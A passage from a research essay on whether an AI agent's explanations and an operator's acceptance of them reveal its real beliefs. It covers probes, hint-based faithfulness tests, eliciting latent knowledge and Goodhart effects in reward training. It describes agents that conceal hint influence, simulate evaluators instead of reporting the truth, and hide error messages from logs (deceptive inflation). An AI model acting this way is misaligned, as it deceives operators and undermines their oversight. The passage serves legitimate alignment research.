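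In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An operator could therefore ask a capable agent how likely it is that the program validates every input. She would probably learn more about what the agent believes from that number than from a flat statement that it does, which the agent could honestly make whether it put the probability at 0.7 or 0.51.

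These results don't rule out consistent pretence. The models had no obvious reason to hide anything, but if one had pretended to hold the same belief across all 16 prompts, a single number would have fitted its answers just as well. Beliefs also varied from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A fresh copy of the agent may therefore not believe what the agent believed when it wrote the patch, which weakens the engineer's test with the log.

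### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, because the language models they had in mind didn't plan far ahead and showed no sign that they would care about winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder's results make this doubt less pressing for capable models. But Herrmann and Levinstein had another reason to look inside a model: researchers can record and alter all of its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

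To read beliefs from activations, researchers use a *probe*, a separate and usually much simpler model that takes activations as input and estimates whether the language model represents a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the patch, they are:

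- *Accuracy*: the probe mostly gives the right answer on settled questions about the code that the agent should be able to answer. Otherwise, true beliefs could not help to explain the agent's success.
- *Coherence*: if the probe gives a high reading for "the program validates every input", it gives a low one for "some inputs skip validation". Rewording a statement makes no difference.
- *Uniformity*: the same probe works for statements about databases, file formats and the other subjects the agent deals with.
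- *Use*: the agent relies on the representation. If a researcher alters the activations so that they represent validation as missing, the agent adds a check or stops calling the patch safe.

A probe can be accurate on some sentences without detecting a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

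Researchers have to use uncontroversial facts as test sentences, and these facts share other properties besides being true. A probe might detect that most Westerners believe a statement, that it is easy to verify online or, in the agent's case, that it appears in the documentation. Such a probe could pass tests of accuracy and coherence and still indicate that the agent believes uploads are validated, even if the agent had read the upload code and knew they were not.

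How an agent uses a belief matters most to the operator, but this is hard to test because it depends on the agent's goals. True beliefs help an agent inform her if it is honest and mislead her if it is deceptive.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. It may reply that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but the language model inside it only estimates which words are likely to come next. Estimating that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, and the system has no way to check its answer against the world.

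In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that this was a claim about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about what such systems ultimately are. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain ways to find things out and act on what they find. His example of the word's original use is a person who goes to see whether a pot is full and reports back. A chatbot that comments on a description of the patch is very unlike this person, while an agent that opens the upload code, sends a malformed file and rewrites the patch when the file gets through is much more similar.

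*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any implicit beliefs large language models have are about statistical correlations between tokens (words or parts of words), because developers train the models from start to finish to predict tokens. If so, the agent has no beliefs about the program, and premise 2 fails for every explanation it gives.

Herrmann and Levinstein had already criticised this kind of inference, because a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model could likewise represent whether code validates its inputs because doing so helps it predict text about code. Their reply shows only that such beliefs are possible. Experiments like Smolin and Wilder's are evidence that capable models have something similar, though a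 sceptic can accept the results and still refuse to call it belief.

### Why ratings measure only plausibility

To predict how the agent will judge the next patch, the operator needs its explanation to be faithful as well as honest.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against comparing explanations with reference explanations written by people, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe the faulty reasoning behind it.

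Better decisions don't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions. An operator of such a system could have an excellent likelihood ratio, and premise 1 would hold, but she would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. For the same reason, in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the students whose scores on law school questions rose with AI explanations may not have learned how the AI reached its answers.

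To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. One method, *erasure*, removes the parts of the input that are important according to the explanation and checks whether the answer changes. In the patch example, the engineer could delete the validation function and ask the agent again. If it still calls the patch safe, the function probably wasn't its reason. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method of explanation to fail some such test, because an explanation simplifies what it describes. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of asking whether it is faithful.

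### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also add something to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

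Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as a suggestion from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an operator who takes length as a sign of openness would be misled.

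Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 percent of those given with a hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 percent, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9 percent for hints that invited the model to agree with someone else's opinion.

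Young also ran a keyword search, which found that the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5 percent of their thinking but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be right, but a keyword search can't distinguish an admission of influence from a passing mention, and a final answer may omit the hint just to be brief. In either case, an operator who reads only the agent's final message could miss a hint that the agent mentioned in its thinking.

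These rates also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, some of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than expected by chance. The rates for the 12 models are therefore not strictly comparable with those that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported.

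A model can fail a hint test and still believe its answer. Suppose a note on the patch says that the lead developer considers it safe. The agent might believe her and then write about validation without mentioning her. Or it might call the patch safe because of the note while still representing it as unsafe. Its explanation would be unfaithful in both cases, but it would misstate the agent's belief about the patch only in the second. The test also covers only cases in which a planted hint changed the model's answer, so a model that acknowledges the hint in 25 percent of them doesn't necessarily give unfaithful explanations three quarters of the time in ordinary use.

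People do badly on similar tests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgments and instead give reasons that seem sensible. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that in many such experiments each participant saw only one condition, and so couldn't have known what difference another would have made. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. An agent's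 message about a finished patch is more like an explanation given afterwards than like thinking aloud.

### Predicting other answers from the explanation

If an explanation describes how a model reasons, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. In their example, GPT-4 answered that BLT sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

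To measure this, the researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then read the original question, answer and explanation, and said what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up question. The *precision* of an explanation is the share of these predictions that matched the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision between 77 and 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference.

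To test the method, the researchers also made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the measure detects explanations that don't match how the model answers.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different people's ratings). The researchers compared four explanations of the same question at a time and measured the precision of each with only a few follow-up questions, so noise may have hidden a modest correlation, but a strong one would probably have shown up. Finding one explanation more plausible than another therefore gave people little reason to expect the model's other answers to be consistent with it.

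*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations on questions without objective answers, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. It avoids factual questions because, if a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a good calculus lesson will help someone predict its answers even if the lesson doesn't describe how the model works. GPT-4 was shown another model's answers and explanations for ten questions, then predicted that model's answers to new, similar questions. On average, GPT-4 predicted no better with any method of explanation, including the model's own written reasons, than with the answers alone.

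Mills and colleagues explained two small models that are now old, so their result is weak evidence about how well a current agent explains itself. The problem with factual questions still affects any agent that is usually right. A correct account of validation would help the operator predict what such an agent says about other programs, whether or not the agent relies on that account. She would learn more from a case where the stated reason does not lead to the right answer. For example, she could show the agent a program that doesn't validate uploads, with a patch that is safe because it can only read the database. If the agent calls this patch safe too, validation may not have been its reason the first time.

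### Reading activations when the answer is wrong

A probe could show what an agent represents without relying on what it says. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared and to make a particular kind of mistake when Bob appeared. In questions about sums, for instance, the models learned to call a result correct for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

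They then trained probes on activations from Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 percent meant it did no better than a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes, and 100 percent meant it followed the truth as well as a probe could on Alice's questions. The best method scored 89 percent, or 75 percent when they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones. The harder test is closer to the operator's situation, because she can check an agent's simple claims but needs help with the difficult ones.

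The results depended on where in the network the probe looked. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes copied what the model was about to say. Training on Alice's questions can't rule this out, because the true answer and the model's answer are the same there. (The same kind of ambiguity in training can produce a human simulator.)

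The wording of the questions also affected scores. One method is trained without correct answers and looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite readings. On one model, it scored 67 percent when all the questions in a set had the same format and about zero when the format varied. A method trained with correct answers fell only from 87 to 83 percent. This supports Herrmann and Levinstein's view that coherence alone is too weak a standard.

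Some questions explicitly asked what Bob thinks, so a model that gave Bob's answer was not necessarily misstating its own belief. The experiment shows that probes can often find the truth in a model when the model gives a different answer, but not that they would work on an agent trying to deceive its operator.

Each of these probes answers only one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These oracles could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that was not in the text it was processing. An operator could ask an oracle whether the agent represents uploads as skipping validation, but she would get another written answer, which could also be plausible and wrong.

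Researchers can also test a model's reports about itself by changing its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model as it ran and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, so its reports depended partly on its internal state, but it missed most of the changes. Smolin and Wilder's later finding is more encouraging, although they compared models' stated probabilities with their choices and did not examine activations.

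### Checking a method without seeing the belief

Researchers use probes because they can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they can't check a probe's readings against the beliefs themselves. Every method of reading beliefs has this problem, so researchers have to validate their methods indirectly.

Researchers can start testing a probe on facts that the model almost certainly knows, as Azaria and Mitchell did. But operators most need a probe for claims that they can't check themselves, and one that works on easy facts may fail on those claims. Mallen and colleagues had to define "hard" questions as the more difficult ones in sets with known answers, because they couldn't have scored the probes on questions that experts can't answer.

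Researchers can also plant a belief and test whether a probe detects it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that learned false facts through further training. Standard probes then classified the planted falsehoods as true and the corresponding real facts as false. The probes were right only if the training changed what the models believed and not just how they talked about these subjects, which the probe readings alone can't settle. Stating the false facts in a prompt had a similar effect on the probes' classifications. More demanding probes could still distinguish most of the planted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

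The best way to avoid the circularity is to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's statements or human judgments, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose the agent tells the operator that the program validates every input. When she asks it to break into a test version, it tries the upload form first, and a probe that has worked on similar code gives a low reading for the statement about validation. Together, these results give the operator good reason to doubt that the agent believes its explanation. The agent might have tried the upload form out of habit, and the probe might have responded to the statement's wording, but these possibilities are unrelated and unlikely to occur together.

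## What training on acceptance rewards in theory

The inference from acceptance to a correct belief also depends on premise 4, that premises 1 and 2 still hold after training has rewarded the agent for acceptance. People accept some explanations because they are true and others because they are persuasive, and the agent earns the same reward either way. Simple mathematical models show what this reward favours and under which assumptions.

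### Selecting for truth and persuasiveness together

Suppose the agent writes many drafts of an explanation, and a reward model scores each by how readily operators would probably accept it. Let the score be

S = T + P

where T is how accurate the draft is and P is how persuasive it is for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Measure both from the average draft, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. The expected accuracy of a draft with score s is then

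E(T | S = s) = s × Var(T) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(P))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts accuracy from the score. This slope equals the covariance of accuracy and the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because T and P are independent, the covariance of T with T + P is Var(T). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version of the formula that holds for any means, and interprets it as showing that the effect of selection is split between real value and noise in proportion to their variances.

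If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score comes from persuasiveness. With both standard deviations set to 1, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 on average, split equally between accuracy and persuasiveness. An operator who took the score as a measure of accuracy would overestimate the draft's accuracy by a factor of two.

This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The chosen players will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

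Accuracy still rises under these assumptions. The highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts has an average accuracy of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the highest-scoring of 100. But an operator who sees only an agent's most acceptable drafts will find the score less useful for telling which are accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy is 0.71 across all drafts and only 0.30 among the top 1 percent, because these drafts have similar scores but still differ a good deal in accuracy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with normally distributed errors, this correlation approaches zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter.

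### When more selection lowers accuracy

Now suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score regardless of the draft's accuracy, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the patch. The table shows the average accuracy of the winning draft.

| Drafts to choose from | Without the phrase | With the phrase in 1 draft per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
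| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the phrase, and a draft that contains it almost always wins. With 10,000 drafts, about ten contain it, and the winner is the best of those ten, however accurate the other 9,990 are.

In this example accuracy eventually recovers, because every winning draft has the same phrase. It need not recover if there are always rarer phrases with larger effects. Errors have a *heavy tail* if very large ones are much more common than on a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied RLHF with its usual penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. If the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing the penalty allows the best-scoring model to reach any level of real value. If the tails are heavy, some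 models can earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The errors in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, but they warn that those in future sources of reward may not. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, the score can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

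Accuracy can also fall with ordinary bell curves if accurate explanations tend to be less persuasive, for instance because they need more caveats. The slope then becomes

(Var(T) + Cov(T, P)) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(P) + 2 × Cov(T, P))

Suppose that accuracy has a variance of 1, persuasiveness has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The slope is then −0.25, so accuracy falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. For the slope to be negative, accuracy and persuasiveness must be negatively related, and persuasiveness must also vary more than accuracy. If their variances are equal, the slope stays at one half. Persuasiveness seems likely to vary more for an agent that can describe the same facts in many different ways.

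*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines this kind of dependence for other distributions. In one example, large errors mostly occur where real value is low, so selecting for the score reduces real value. Real value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so a light tail does not protect against this loss when errors and real value are related.

Finally, strong selection can produce explanations unlike any that people have judged before. *Embedded Agency* calls this *extremal* Goodhart and warns that the problem may not be visible under weak selection. For example, explanations that name specific functions may usually come from agents that have read the code. An operator's trust in such explanations is then justified until training produces an agent that names functions in every explanation, whether or not it has read the code.

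If accuracy and persuasiveness were independent and normally distributed, accuracy would always rise with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which real value eventually fell and concludes that at least one of the two assumptions must have been wrong.

### The vault and the diamond

Selection among drafts mostly threatens premise 1, because it favours false explanations that operators accept. Training can also change how an agent arrives at its answers, which threatens premise 2. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video would look good to people.

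Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. In one, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera facing a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video shows nothing wrong, but to predict it, the predictor must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations. The owner would therefore like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still in the room.

To make this possible, developers could add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They could train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do well in this training:

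- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each position in space, the translator checks whether any position inside the vault contains a diamond.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator both report that the diamond is there when it plainly is, and that it is gone when it plainly isn't. When the thief uses the screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

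An agent that maintains software could become either a direct translator or a human simulator. If an engineer asked whether the program validates every input, a direct translator would report what it represents about the upload code. A human simulator would predict what the engineer would conclude from the files she is likely to read. She would find that answer convincing because it would match her own conclusion, so her acceptance would show that the agent had predicted her opinion correctly, but not what it represented about the code.

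### A training set of 1,000 cases

Suppose that people label 1,000 cases as "safe" or "stolen", and that training favours the reporter whose answers match the most labels.

| Labels | Matched by the direct translator | Matched by the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 predictable mistakes | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 random slips | 980 | 980 |

If every label is correct, the two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, score equally, so training does not favor honesty. Predictable labelling mistakes favor the human simulator. For instance, if people always write "safe" when a thief has replaced the diamond with a good glass copy, the human simulator also answers "safe" and matches the label, while the direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong. Random mistakes, such as a tired labeller pressing the wrong button, favor neither reporter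 because neither can predict them.

Christiano and colleagues think that labelling mistakes are probably the easier problem. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, use a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that most favour the human simulator. Mistakes are easier to avoid when the reporter needs fewer labels. An error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is low enough for training on 10,000 labels, whereas training on a billion labels may need a rate of about one in a billion.

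The tie under perfect labels is harder to break. One idea is to have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the case, since that person knows what happened even when an observer would be fooled. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then score lower. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would still match the labels. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no human understood, and nobody could label such a case.

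### Three theorems

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues made this argument mathematically precise. Their evaluator may be a person or any other source of feedback, and it rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every distribution considered, where a distribution specifies how likely different situations are. They proved three main results:

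- *Theorem 4.1*: In suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess the answer to a question correctly, there is a level of capability above which its best guess is always correct. Its honest policies are then exactly its truthful ones.
- *Theorem 5.1*: If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.
- *Theorem 5.2*: Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under another distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

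Theorem 4.1 relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well enough under many changes to its environment must have an accurate model of it. "In a position to guess correctly" is a strong condition, because it requires that someone with a perfect model of the world could be certain of the answer from what the agent observes. The football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time doesn't meet it, however capable he is. An agent that has read all of the program's code might meet it when the question is whether uploads skip validation.

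Where the theorem applies, honesty would be enough to make the agent's answers true, and the operator's acceptance would add nothing. The other two theorems show why rewarding true answers can still fail to produce honest agents.

A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict, given what it observes, differs from its best guess at the truth. The 20 predictable labelling mistakes are learnable, but the random slips are not, because the evaluator is still most likely to give the correct label. When the two guesses differ, the agent earns the most reward by giving the answer it expects from the evaluator. A sufficiently capable agent knows that this answer is probably false, so it says something it doesn't believe.

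Friedl and colleagues prove Theorem 5.2 by comparing the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour achieves both goals as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. An agent with the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training, but becomes dishonest as soon as it meets a case that the evaluator would get wrong.

The results depend on several assumptions:

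- Each question asks for the value of a single variable, and the agent states one value without a probability.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way.
- The agent is not mistaken about what it observes.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world, and makes mistakes only because it lacks information.
- For Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, the agent makes one decision and receives one reward. The best decision depends on how the world is, and the decision changes nothing else that affects the reward. Even then, the theorems cover almost all such environments, not every one.

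The last assumption means that the agent's answer cannot change the evaluator's opinion, so the agent gains only by matching it. But an explanation may change an operator's mind, so an agent can also earn her acceptance by persuading her. Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover rewards earned this way.

### Whether training would produce a human simulator

Theorem 5.2 establishes only that training *may* produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore shows that developers whose strategy is indifferent between an honest agent and a simulator cannot be certain their agent is honest, but it doesn't give the probability that the agent is dishonest. A perfect training record, however long, is equally likely from either agent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and developers need some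 other reason to expect honesty.

One such reason might be that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that if a model has a clear concept of what its trainers want, adopting that concept may be simpler than copying their errors. They cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes but copied others. Harris and colleagues think mistakes are most likely to persist when a simple rule predicts them, such as that raters like answers that agree with their views.

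The direct translator may be the simpler reporter, because it only has to find a few of the predictor's concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator could become the simpler one as predictors grow. A model of human reasoning stays the same size, but translation might become more complicated as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour will also already contain a model of human reasoning, which the simulator could reuse.

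Suppose, as a rough model, that training favours whichever reporter takes the fewest bits to write down, including a list of the labels it gets wrong. If 20 of 1,000 labels are predictable mistakes, the simulator reproduces them, but the direct translator has to list them, which takes about 138 bits, or roughly 17 characters of text. The direct translator would win if its rule were shorter than the simulator's by more than that. With a million labels and the same error rate, the list would take about 141,000 bits. The list keeps growing with the training set, while the translator's advantage in simplicity stays fixed.

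A reporter could also translate directly in most cases and copy only the mistakes that occur in its training data. It might call a glass copy a diamond but still report a thief who used a screen. Such a reporter is dishonest under Theorem 5.1 because it gives false answers that it doesn't believe, but an operator would be far better off with it than with one that simulated her opinion on everything.

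Researchers have tried to change training so that it reliably favours the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest that drew 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. If a thief raises the screen a little faster in each attempt, the diamond is stolen every time, but the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen rises too fast for the camera to catch. The Center replied that the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where a tiny change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning, in which case the direct translator's answers would also seem to change abruptly.

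The Center found a possible failure for each main family of proposals. It wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal for any conceivable failure, however unlikely. The contest therefore shows that nobody had found a method guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

Some researchers object more fundamentally that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. On their view, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced the rewarded answer. If a model starts out basing its answers on its representation of the world, and people usually reward it for being right, training may just strengthen that habit. Occasionally rewarding a false answer wouldn't turn it into a model that seeks approval.

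This is a good objection to treating Theorem 5.1 as a forecast, because the theorem concerns agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training may never produce one. But training can favor the human simulator even if it doesn't seek reward, as long as its answers fit the labels, and each predictable mistake people make in labeling favors it over the direct translator. Which of the two training produces depends on what the model could already do when training began and on how often people make predictable mistakes, and the theorems specify neither.

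### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even careful and competent people make predictable mistakes if they can't see everything an agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only a log. She judges how likely each possible course of events is, and rates the agent by how good they would be on average. Standard RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to produce logs that look good to her.

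In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages by discarding them before they reach the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 and a visible failure −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, which is lower because nobody knows to repair it. If the agent doesn't hide errors, its work is worth 0.5 on average, and the log shows this. If it hides them, its work is worth 0 on average.

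If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may have hidden a failure, or it may never have tried, which would be worth 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, she rates this case at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 2.7, so training favours it. Honest logging would earn more only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

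Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than she would overestimate the best possible agent's, and it looks better to her as a result. They define the term without referring to the agent's beliefs or intentions, so an agent can meet the definition without stating anything false.

The second failure, *overjustification*, occurs when an agent makes its work less valuable in order to look good. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the evaluator and normally leaves no message. The agent can produce a long log that proves its success, but the log takes up evaluator time worth 2. If she thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, she rates silence at 3. She rates the long log at 4, so training favours it, although silent success would have been worth 6 to her. Lang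 and colleagues compare this with a student who uses a whole weekly meeting with a supervisor to describe last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. What the evaluator sees must depend only on what happened, with no random variation. The agent that looks best to her must not be one of the truly best agents, and the truly best agent that it is compared with must not be one of those that look best. The proof rests on an identity:

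apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

An agent trained to look its best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best agent, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must also be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved in every situation and applied Bayes' rule correctly, her ratings would be right on average. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows this about the prosecutor, but an operator doesn't know it about an agent that is still being trained, because each round of training can change how the agent behaves.

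### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what the evaluator believed when she gave a rating, they could treat it as a rating of what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes reveals exactly what she values, but not always. In the first installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose she considers both settings equally likely and rates that log at 6. She might value a success at 6 under either setting, or at 0 with honest logging and 12 with the agent set to hide errors, since both pairs average to 6. A system that inferred the second pair would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

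The researchers tested the idea with a simulated evaluator on four versions of their two examples. Standard RLHF never produced the best policy. The corrected method produced it in three versions, but in one of those the ratings didn't fully determine the evaluator's values, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

The method also needs the probability that the evaluator gives to every possible course of events, which nobody could write down for a real person. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest instead modelling a few features that she cares about. Their example is a known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes just moved between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. If developers know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp,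 they can use the approval to reward real grasping.

Developers can use a richer model that *covers* the evaluator's beliefs instead of describing them exactly. Such a model can represent every set of values and ratings that her real beliefs allow. The ratings must still be varied enough to determine her values within that model. Lang and Forré propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they describe the proposal as preliminary. For the software agent, developers would need to record what the engineer thought the patch did as well as whether she approved it.

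### Describing the evaluator to the model

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues proposed *evaluation-conditioned training*, which leaves the flawed feedback as it is and tells the model about the flaws. Each training case includes a short description of whoever will judge the answer. When people later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. If the model has learned to give each evaluator what that evaluator wants, it should give its own best guess to one who wants the truth. A human simulator would then be useful if it could simulate someone who is never fooled.

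Harris and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Saying that a wrong answer was wrong earned 1 point, and saying that it was right earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. In the new method, the model's input included a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility, from 33 to 100 percent. After training, the researchers set the label to 0 percent, a value the model had never seen.

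| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Random labels | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

The figures are averages over nine runs, and the runs with correct labels varied widely. Six of them learned to respond strongly to the label, while three kept the original model's tendency to agree with the user.

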